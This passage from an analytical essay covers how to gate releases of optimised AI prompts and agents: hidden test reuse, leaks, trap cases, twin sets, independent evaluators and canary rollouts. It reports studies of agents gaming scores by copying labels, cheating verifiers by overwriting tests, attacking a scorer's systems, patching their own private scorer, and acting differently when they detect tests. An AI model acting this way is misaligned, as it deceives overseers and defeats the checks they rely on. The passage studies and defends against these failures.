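Reusing the whole set is better than dividing it, as long as the gate returns only verdicts. Noise in the small fresh samples reduces precision more than reuse does. However, reuse requires running each candidate on 20 times as many cases, and a single leak would spoil all 5,000.

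Rotating test sets is a compromise. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to validation data after each round. The developers can then study the retired cases in detail and learn why earlier candidates failed. For a support assistant, rotation also keeps the hidden set up to date, because the gate holder can write each new set from recent requests.

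A query budget fixes in advance how many verdicts a test set may give. The gate holder can calculate it from the largest acceptable overstatement by rearranging the formula to k = (2nε² − ln(1/δ))/ln 2. If the gate holder can accept 3 points, a set of 5,000 cases can give eight verdicts and still guarantee that limit for the next candidate. A set of 500 cases cannot guarantee it even on first use.

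### Regimes

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) recorded the outcome of every candidate in a loop that reused its held-out questions. The loop improves an agent that answers questions about long chat histories from LongMemEval-S, a 500-question benchmark. It sorts the agent's failures by cause, then has a language model write a repair for the most common cause that it can address. Most of the successful repairs added instructions to the agent's prompt.

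Each repair must first pass code checks and a trial run. It must then reduce the targeted failures on 50 development questions without lowering the overall score. Finally, it must not lower the score on 100 held-out questions. The loop promotes any repair that meets these conditions and builds the next one on top of it.

Nakajima ran the loop on five random splits of the benchmark:

| Split | Held-out score before | After | Questions fixed | Questions broken | Promotions | p-value |
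|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 23 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 101 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |

The gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. Only split 5 remains significant after correcting for five tests, and even its p-value is too low, because the loop had already used the same 100 questions to decide on four promotions. The final scores also come from the questions that the gate used, so those questions are validation data under the earlier classification. Nakajima acknowledges this and suggests a final test on a third set. The five splits are also not fully independent, because they draw on the same 500 questions.

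The gains have some support from a run in which Nakajima had a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the repairs. Three of the five splits improved by 0.06 to 0.11, but the loop promoted nothing on the other two. However, every promoted prompt told the agent to answer directly instead of hedging, and a language model judged the answers. Some questions may therefore count as fixed only because the judge scored confident replies higher.

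An earlier run shows why a held-out score is useful. One prompt raised the development score by 0.18, from 0.70 to 0.88, but raised the held-out score by only 0.04. The gate measured this smaller gain and then accepted the whole prompt, including clauses written for particular development questions, such as one about counting weddings. Nakajima's statement that the gate kept the overfitted portion out is therefore not quite right.

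The abstract also credits the held-out gate with rejecting many overfitted candidates, including nearly every repair that changed how the agent ranked retrieved text, but the counts do not support this. Of 44 candidates, the code checks rejected one, the development check 27, and the held-out gate two. The loop promoted the other 14. Of the 13 ranking repairs, the development check rejected nine and the held-out gate two. Most rejections were therefore based on questions that the optimiser was already using.

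Like other non-regression rules, the gate also often let useless repairs pass. Repeated runs of the same agent varied by about 2 to 4 points. In split 101, the loop promoted six repairs and finished with a gain of 0.01. One repair changed the ranking. The other five changed the prompt, and their reported held-out gains were 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, 0.00 and 0.01.

According to Nakajima, each figure compares a repair with the version just before it. But the last figure exactly matches the split's total gain, including the counts of seven questions fixed and six broken, and the same is true of split 5. The figures may therefore measure the gain over the original agent instead. If so, the fourth prompt change lowered the score by about 9 points and still passed the gate. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 0.02 and stopping when gains level off, but has not tested either rule.

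### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Researchers had reused public test sets for years and expected to find serious overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues checked for it by building new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and each one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had not caused the drop.

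Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were deeply surprised by these results. One explanation, which Blum and Hardt had already suggested, is that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are behaving as if the Ladder were in place. Competitors' models also tend to make similar mistakes, which leaves fewer ways to gain an advantage by luck.

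Automatic searches have a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed searches for training settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs. Bertran and colleagues' summary of the study adds that the overfitting was usually mild but sometimes led the search to choose settings that did worse than the defaults.

Bertran and colleagues also tested research agents based on Claude Opus, which repeatedly edited and ran training code on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Some agents received exact validation scores for several hundred rounds, yet the validation and hidden results stayed close throughout. Agents that received only the one-bit answer did as well on hidden data as those given exact scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the validation and hidden scores differed by at most 1.9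 points.

They attribute this to the simplicity of good strategies. A second agent, which had no access to the validation data, received a description of what the first had done. The description was at most 32 tokens, too short to hold much information about quirks of the validation set. The second agent still matched the first agent's result to within 5% at 38 of 41 stages.

Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden test result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

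These findings are encouraging for a gate that keeps its cases hidden, but they do not transfer easily to prompt optimisation. The validation sets in the main experiments had at least 5,000 examples and exact measures of success. Prompt optimisers often use a language-model judge and only a few dozen cases. That was too few to distinguish Ji's two optimised prompts. Optimised prompts are also less compact than the agents' strategies, and can run to thousands of words and include facts copied from individual cases.

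### Direct leaks

Reuse reveals information gradually, whereas a leak can reveal the answers all at once. The agents in Wahi's PROCTOR work found the answers in cached results. An evaluation log can also leak them if it records the expected answer next to each reply and the optimiser reads the log to diagnose failures. Error messages are easy to overlook, but a scorer that stops with "expected a refund of £40, received £35" reveals the answer to that case. Hidden cases can also enter a model's training data, for instance if developers fine-tune the support assistant on the customer transcripts that the gate holder used to write the cases.

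Some agents will use any answers they can reach. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a study in which a simulated user saw only an agent's score on a labelled public file and kept pressing the agent to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs that raised the public score without improving a hidden one, mostly by copying the public labels or training on them. More capable models did this more often, and greater pressure made it happen sooner. Telling the agents not to use the labels mostly stopped it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had attacked an outside company's systems, apparently mainly to find out how their scorer worked.

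*HarnessEvolve* (2026) looks for leaks by inspecting the candidate itself. A separate language model checks every file that the optimiser has edited and rates from 0 to 1 how far it embeds failed questions and their answers. The system rejects the edit if any rating exceeds a limit, or if the edit adds too many worked examples. This should catch copied text, but it is less likely to catch a general-sounding rule that fits only the leaked cases. An optimiser might also learn to make edits that leak answers but still get low ratings from the checker.

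### Planted impossible cases

The gate holder can plant impossible cases in the test set to detect leaks. For example, they might write a request for the delivery date of an order that exists in no database and record a random date as the correct answer. An honest assistant will fail this case because it will say that it cannot find the order, so a pass suggests that the answer has leaked.

More traps can catch smaller leaks. If a candidate copies the answers to a randomly chosen fraction c of the hidden cases, and the set contains r traps, it will copy at least one trap's answer with probability 1 − (1 − c)^r. With 20 traps, that probability is 88% if 10% of the answers leak, but only 18% if 1% leak.

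The recorded answer to a trap case must be impossible to guess. A yes-or-no trap is almost useless, because a system without access to the answer would still match it half the time. The gate holder should leave trap cases out of the score and check them by exact match, since a lenient language-model judge might accept a polite apology.

Traps only detect candidates that use leaked answers without checking them. An agent that notices something odd about a case can fail it deliberately and copy the rest. A prompt tuned to leaked questions, but not to their answers, would not trigger a trap. A trap stops working once the developers learn which case it was, so the gate holder should report a leak without identifying the case that revealed it.

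### Fresh twin sets

To find leaks that traps miss, the gate holder can prepare a second test set in the same way as the first and keep it sealed. Its cases might be copies of the first set's cases with different names, amounts and order numbers, or they might come from other requests of the same kinds. From time to time, the gate holder runs the current version on both sets. A much higher score on the used set suggests that its cases have leaked or that the developers have gradually fitted their prompts to them.

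A small gap between the two sets' scores proves little. With 1,000 cases in each set and scores near 80%, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the check has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points but would usually miss one of 2 points.

Scores can be lower on the twin set just because its cases are harder, which was the main reason scores fell on the new images in the ImageNet study. The gate holder can allow for this by also running an old version of the assistant, frozen before the hidden set came into use. If the current version scores 6 points lower on the twin set than on the hidden set, and the old version scores 5 points lower, the new cases are probably just harder. If the current version scores 6 points lower but the old version scores the same on both, the hidden set has probably worn out.

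Bertran and colleagues used another check that needs no new cases. They gave a fresh agent a summary of at most 128 tokens and asked it to reproduce the first agent's result. When it couldn't, they flagged the stage as overfitted. This caught all 38 overfitted stages but also flagged six of the 64 others. The method would raise more false alarms for a support assistant, because its prompt may properly contain pages of refund rules that nobody could fit into 128 tokens.

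## Who should hold the gate

The gate's holder has to count the verdicts issued from the hidden set, plant its traps and keep its twin set sealed. The optimiser must have no influence over the holder. For the support assistant, the holder could be an isolated program, a second team in the same company, or an outside body.

The earlier candidate gained 3 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 5.0, which was inconclusive because the rule required a gain of at least 2. An optimiser that could read the hidden cases would fit the next prompt to them. The developers could make the same data pass by lowering the minimum gain to half a point, and a manager who has promised the release by Friday might press them to do it. Even if everyone behaves well, developers who wrote both the development and hidden cases have probably overlooked the same kinds of request in both.

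| | Separate process | Another team | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the cases | Stops the optimiser, but developers can still look | Stops the developers too | Stops both, unless the cases pass through the company's servers |
| Moving the threshold | Remains, because developers configure the process | Stops it if the team controls the release | Stops it only if a contract or law binds the company |
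| Pressure to ship | Remains | Remains, because both teams answer to the same executives | Weaker, but can return through fees and access |
| Shared mistakes | Remain | Fewer, if the team writes its own cases | Fewer, unless it uses the same judge |
| Rough cost | Some engineering and hours of computing | Permanent staff and days per release | Weeks or months, and access to confidential material |

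### A separate process

In SEAL, software chose the audit cases and hid them from the agent. Keeping the candidate separate from the scorer is fairly simple when the candidate is a prompt, since the gate holder runs it and only text comes back. Agent code is harder to contain because it runs as a program and can leave behind files that interfere with the scorer.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much isolation helps. In the benchmarks they used, an agent completes a task on a computer, and a script called the verifier checks the result. In a preliminary audit, they told three frontier models to get full marks without doing the work. Without seeing the verifiers' code, the models found a way to cheat in 409 of 1,860 tasks.

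As a first defence, the researchers ran each verifier in its own sandbox and copied in only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. Their second defence was a loop of attack and repair. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the verifier's code, looked for a way to cheat, and then wrote a patch. The system kept the patch only if known honest solutions still passed, a fresh attempt at the task succeeded, and a reviewer found that the patch preserved the task's requirements. The next attack targeted the patched version.

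On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, Zeng and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, try to cheat. The table shows how often it succeeded, depending on what it knew:

| Verifier | No help | Given known exploits | Could read the verifier's code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in the agent's workspace | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In its own sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
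| Sandbox and a single repair | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Sandbox and up to 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The sandbox alone defeated most of the known exploits but did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the scoring code. Repeated repair helped more, but almost two-thirds of attacks by such an attacker still succeeded. Results were similar on KernelBench, a set of tasks on speeding up graphics-processor code. There, the success rate fell from 93.1% to zero for attackers who couldn't see the scoring code, but was still 81.1% for those who could. A gate holder should therefore hide the scoring code as well as the cases.

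One Terminal Bench task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single repair was not enough. At first the sandbox accepted the agent's whole working folder, so the agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The repair model restricted the transfer to one file and added new tests. The attacker then disabled the function those tests used to compare numbers. The next repair replaced that function, and the attacker overwrote the replacement. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests and ended the run early. Opus 5 beat the version with a single repair in all three attempts and the final version in none.

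Repairs can also make a gate unfair. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the checks on patches, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

The attack rates come from models that were told to cheat, so an ordinary optimiser would presumably cheat less often. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, decided which attacks counted as successful. The researchers checked 49 environments by hand in the preliminary audit and found no false accusations of cheating, but that check could not reveal cheating that a judge had missed.

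### Separating the signals inside a search

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that builds separation into the search itself. In the inner loop, a machine-learning research agent improves a program using a public score. In the outer loop, an optimiser rewrites the agent's code and keeps the rewrite only if the new agent's programs score higher on private data that the agent never sees. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

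The researchers then tested whether the agents had become more or less inclined to game their scores. Each agent wrote graphics-processor code that looked fast when timed alone, and the researchers ran that code in real training programs to check whether it was still fast. On 38 held-out pairs of code and training program, the starting agent gamed its score 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a version from the middle of the search and 32% for the final one. A production agent that people had developed over two years also gamed its score 39% of the time.

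These percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 pairs, so the final agent beat the human-designed one by only three pairs. Srikanth and colleagues also ran no comparison without the separation, and they say they cannot tell which rewrites reduced the gaming. One plausible cause is a warning in the final agent's prompts that a private test will score the work and that robust solutions are preferable.

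The inner agent never received the private scores, but the outer optimiser received the score of every earlier rewrite, so the private cases were development data for the optimiser. Four other benchmarks give better evidence of improvement, because they were not used in the search and the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on them. All the researchers work at Weco AI, which makes these agents.

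The separation was also incomplete. One task's private scoring script failed every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but a candidate that can change its own private score could also do so dishonestly. A properly isolated gate would have left the bug for a person to fix.

### Another team in the same company

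Whoever configures an isolated process controls what it does. PROCTOR divides roles among several models but has the same limit, because one group of developers sets the rules for all of them. If another team holds the hidden cases and the written rule, the developers cannot quietly change either.

Banks have done something similar for years with the statistical models they use to price loans and measure risk. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance letter on these models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

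Many internal gates probably lack the third quality, the power to stop a release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one whose rejection stops the work. For the support assistant, the gate team should control the release key, so that no prompt goes live without the team's approval. Otherwise, the developers can log the failure and ship anyway.

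Under the bank guidance, validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model before then if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A release gate needs a similar written exception, because without one people will probably make an informal exception with no limits in the first emergency.

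The guidance is a weaker legal precedent than its reputation might suggest. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, so it would not cover a bank's own support assistant. Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), accompanies the new text. The OCC, which regulates national banks, planned with the other agencies to ask banks about their use of generative and agentic AI. The Financial Express notes that such a request imposes no new rules.

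Giving the gate to another team means paying more salaries and adds days to each release. It also only partly solves two of the original problems, because both teams usually answer to executives who want to release the product, and colleagues who share training material and a judge model tend to share blind spots. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

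### Independent institutions and independent measurements

An outside body does not necessarily make an independent measurement. If an outside laboratory wrote fresh cases but scored them with the lenient judge from the earlier example, it would report the same imaginary 6-point gain. The company could then advertise the gain as independently verified.

An internal team could do better, even though it is not independent of the company, by using a measurement that is independent of the judge. It might have people read a sample of replies, or check whether the assistant's refunds match the company's records.

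A gate holder should therefore state in every verdict who could have influenced the decision and which parts of the measurement the developers had also used, such as the source of the cases, the judge, the reference answers or the harness. Zhou's experiments showed that a judge from another model family is only a partial remedy.

### What a gate holder must control besides the questions

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows why ownership matters. Its maker, the research institute Epoch AI, disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the original 300 problems and had access to their solutions. In response, Epoch planned a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. A much higher score on the other 250 would suggest that access had helped a model.

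This protects better against a large leak than a small one. With scores near 50%, the difference between 50 holdout problems and 250 others has a standard error of almost 8 points, so a gap would have to be about 22 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The owner can also still study the questions if only the solutions are withheld. Similarly, developers of a support assistant who can read the hidden requests but not the correct replies could still write rules for those requests.

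Whoever holds the gate needs to control the harness as well as the cases and answers. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. With a pass mark of 80%, the choice of harness would have decided whether the model passed.

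Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. OpenAI points out that a harness can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, so evaluators should state which claim their setup was designed to test. For a release decision, it is usually best to run both versions in the harness used in live service. If the developers supply a better harness for the candidate alone, the gate measures the combined effect of the harness and the prompt, which is acceptable only if the company intends to release both.

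The gate holder should also fix the number of attempts and the time limit. A candidate that gets three attempts at each request will often beat an incumbent that gets one.

### Outside evaluators before a release

Three outside bodies often examine the most capable AI models before release: METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR, a nonprofit, has carried out several reviews of Risk Reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). AISI tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI describes one set of cyber tests in which AISI turned off the classifiers that normally restrict such requests, so that it could measure what the underlying model could do. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits AISI and CAISI with capability assessments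 and work on safeguards against biological misuse that led to improvements, though this is OpenAI's own account.

These examinations test whether a model is dangerous, whereas a hidden gate tests whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. None of the three bodies can block a release. They work by agreement with the developer, who decides what to do about the findings. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as the US aviation authority requires aircraft to pass inspection.

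The law has not given outsiders the right to stop a release. In September 2026, six large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators. SB 315, an Illinois measure that Anthropic supported, requires outside audits from 2028, but an audit requirement gives outsiders only a right to inspect.

The same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators there would also have "employee-like access". By late November, the two companies had carried out these pledges quite differently.

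Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun work as an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish.

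OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and expects to test its monitoring again.
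- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's existing alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, with OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The assessors get model checkpoints, source code and training data, but only what each assessment requires. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies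 that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to employee-like access but covers only one evaluator. Both companies still make their own release decisions.

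METR will examine training checkpoints and run its own experiments at OpenAI, within the agreed limits on access, so it may find things that the company's tests missed. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but it depends more on evidence the company has already gathered.

### The case against outside gates

A company may want to change its support assistant's prompt every week, while the OpenAI pilots run for six weeks to four months. Having an outside body review each new prompt could delay a useful fix for longer than the fault would have lasted. The outside body could instead keep the hidden cases and run an automatic test that returns only a pass or fail within hours. Or it could inspect the company's internal gate a few times a year by submitting deliberately damaged prompts and checking whether anyone had changed a threshold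 after seeing a result. For most prompts, an internal team with its own cases and control of the release key is probably enough. Longer outside review makes more sense when a bad release could seriously harm people outside the company.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to NDTV, Reuters reported before the October announcement that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

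Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is one compromise. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not how important it was.

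An outside body that holds the gate also needs to keep its hidden cases secret from the company. If it sends them to a model through the company's servers, the company may log them. The outside body can run the test in an environment where the company has agreed to keep no records, but then it has to verify or trust that the company complies.

Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI has reported cases in which its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by outside testers. AISI had enabled internet access to make its test realistic, while the security firm Irregular had intended its test to be isolated. The models ran with reduced safeguards in both tests. Testers who receive powerful systems need security comparable to the developer's, which raises the cost of testing and limits who can do it.

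Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and METR is working with both companies. An outsider examining a support assistant would also know less than the company's staff about refund rules and customers. Closer access would partly help, and Von Arx argues for interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI, however, argues for using outsiders to protect against "self-confirmation". People who built a system know it best, but they are more likely to share the assumption that caused its fault.

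Evaluators who need a company's permission for access may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement. Some relationships are closer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined, and he likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules address personal interests, but evaluators still depend on the company for access. A fixed contract that the company cannot end because of an unwelcome finding would reduce that dependence, as would payment from a common industry fund. A law could go further by guaranteeing access and letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

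## How a canary rollout exposes a candidate in stages

Whoever holds the gate can test the support assistant's new prompt only on hidden cases written or collected before the release, and customers will keep doing things that nobody anticipated. In its guidance on canarying, Google likewise notes that test environments for ordinary software never match live service exactly, so some defects will reach users however good the tests are. A canary rollout limits how many users those defects reach.

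### What only real use shows

Some requests are new. A product recall may begin on the morning of the release, and no past traffic will contain questions about it.

Long conversations are hard to test because each message depends on the reply before it. A hidden case usually contains the start of a past conversation, including the incumbent's replies, and the candidate writes the next one. In live service, the candidate continues from its own replies, so a small misunderstanding in its second message can grow by the tenth.

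Live service also exposes a candidate to heavy load and failing tools. Google says performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, for instance when many requests try to write to one database. If the refund service stops responding for a few seconds, an agent may retry the refund and pay the customer twice.

Finally, users adapt. If the new prompt grants refunds more readily, some customers will learn to ask for them, and the mix of requests will change.

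There is little public evidence on how many faults canaries catch. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. This estimate is for ordinary software.

### Models that recognise a test

A hidden test can also mislead if the model detects the test and answers more carefully than it would for a customer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Four open models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about four times in five. On some benchmarks, three frontier models gave an average probability above 83% that the transcripts were tests. In an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, summarised in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

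It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Both results could hold, because other work cited in the second paper found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. One outside evaluator was concerned enough to decline to issue an alignment assessment of a model that seemed to recognise its tests.

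Comparing the candidate with the incumbent gives the support assistant some protection against a model that behaves better in tests. Both prompts usually run on the same model, so both scores rise and much of the effect cancels. It would not cancel if the new prompt changed how the model responds to tests. An optimiser that has only seen test cases could also write a rule that applies only to their format, which would improve the candidate's test results even if the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

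### Replaying logged requests

Developers can make tests harder for a candidate to recognise by building them from real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate write a new one, and searches the new replies for misbehaviour.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full results, based on about 1.3 million conversations, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test. It seemed to recognise the traditional tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. However, GPT-5.2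 was replaying its own conversations, while a new candidate has to continue from another model's replies, which might look unfamiliar to it.

Replay was less successful at predicting how often misbehaviour would occur. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replay came closer than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20, but it was no better overall. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay came closer for 8. OpenAI emphasises this second result, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates that change, and nobody knows before a release which ones will.

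The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool for arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and live service. With a perfect copy of live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less than one might expect. However, those releases were similar to one another, and giving a support assistant the ability to issue refunds might change its users' behaviour much more.

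The same language-model graders measured both the forecasts and the actual rates, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the graders were right. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could still affect one of the support assistant's customers every two or three days. The study also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, business customers, and conversations with attachments. A test of a support assistant that receives photos of damaged goods would need to include attachments.

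Replay becomes dangerous when the candidate can use tools, because its tool calls could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra information, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

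Replay will be harder for an outside gate holder because, as OpenAI points out, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error with these chats was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

For the support assistant, the gate holder should replay requests that arrived after the developers froze the candidate, because the optimiser may have learned from older ones.

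### From replay to full release

If the support assistant gets a new prompt every two weeks, its release plan might look like this:

| Stage | People exposed | What operators measure | Duration | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | Harmful replies, broken formats | Hours | Gate holder |
| Shadow run | None | Speed, cost and tool errors under live load | One day, including the busiest hours | Engineer on duty |
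| Internal users | Employees | Confusing replies, long conversations | Two days | Any tester |
| 1% of customers | About 1,000 requests a day | Crashes, failed requests, serious complaints | One day | Automatic limits, engineer on duty |
| 10%, then 50% | 10,000 to 50,000 requests a day | Requests resolved, repeat contacts, protected capabilities | A week | Automatic limits, engineer on duty, gate holder |
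| Full release | Everyone | Rare faults, total load | Until the next release | Engineer on duty |

The durations and percentages are examples. Google advises choosing them to suit the pace of releases, traffic volume and the variety of requests.

During the shadow run, engineers have to disable or simulate any tool that has side effects, or a customer may receive two refunds for one request. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system might charge real credit cards. In both the shadow run and replay, the candidate continues from the incumbent's replies instead of its own, so neither stage tests how it would carry on a long conversation by itself.

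Employees are the first people to have whole conversations with the candidate. They quickly find replies that make no sense, but their experience is a poor guide to what customers will experience, because employees know the product and are not anxiously waiting for a refund.

The first group of customers is small because nobody yet knows how the candidate behaves. Google recommends judging this stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leaving subtler measures until the group is larger. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the release tool Spinnaker, suggests measuring latency, errors and saturation (how close a system is to its capacity). None of these would detect a wrong answer given quickly and politely, so the support assistant's operators also need to track how many requests it resolves and how many customers have to ask again.

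Operators must calculate every measure separately for each version. In one of Google's examples, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but serves only 5% of traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is about 1%, which is easy to overlook. An hourly error count is also misleading for a 30-minute canary, because it includes errors from before the canary began.

Some plans start with a larger group. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that tests a repaired agent offline, gives it about 10% of live traffic, and rolls it back automatically if its quality falls. The paper's case study uses invented figures, so it does not show how well this works. A 10% share may suit a service with few requests, but for the support assistant it would send 10,000 requests to the candidate on the first day.

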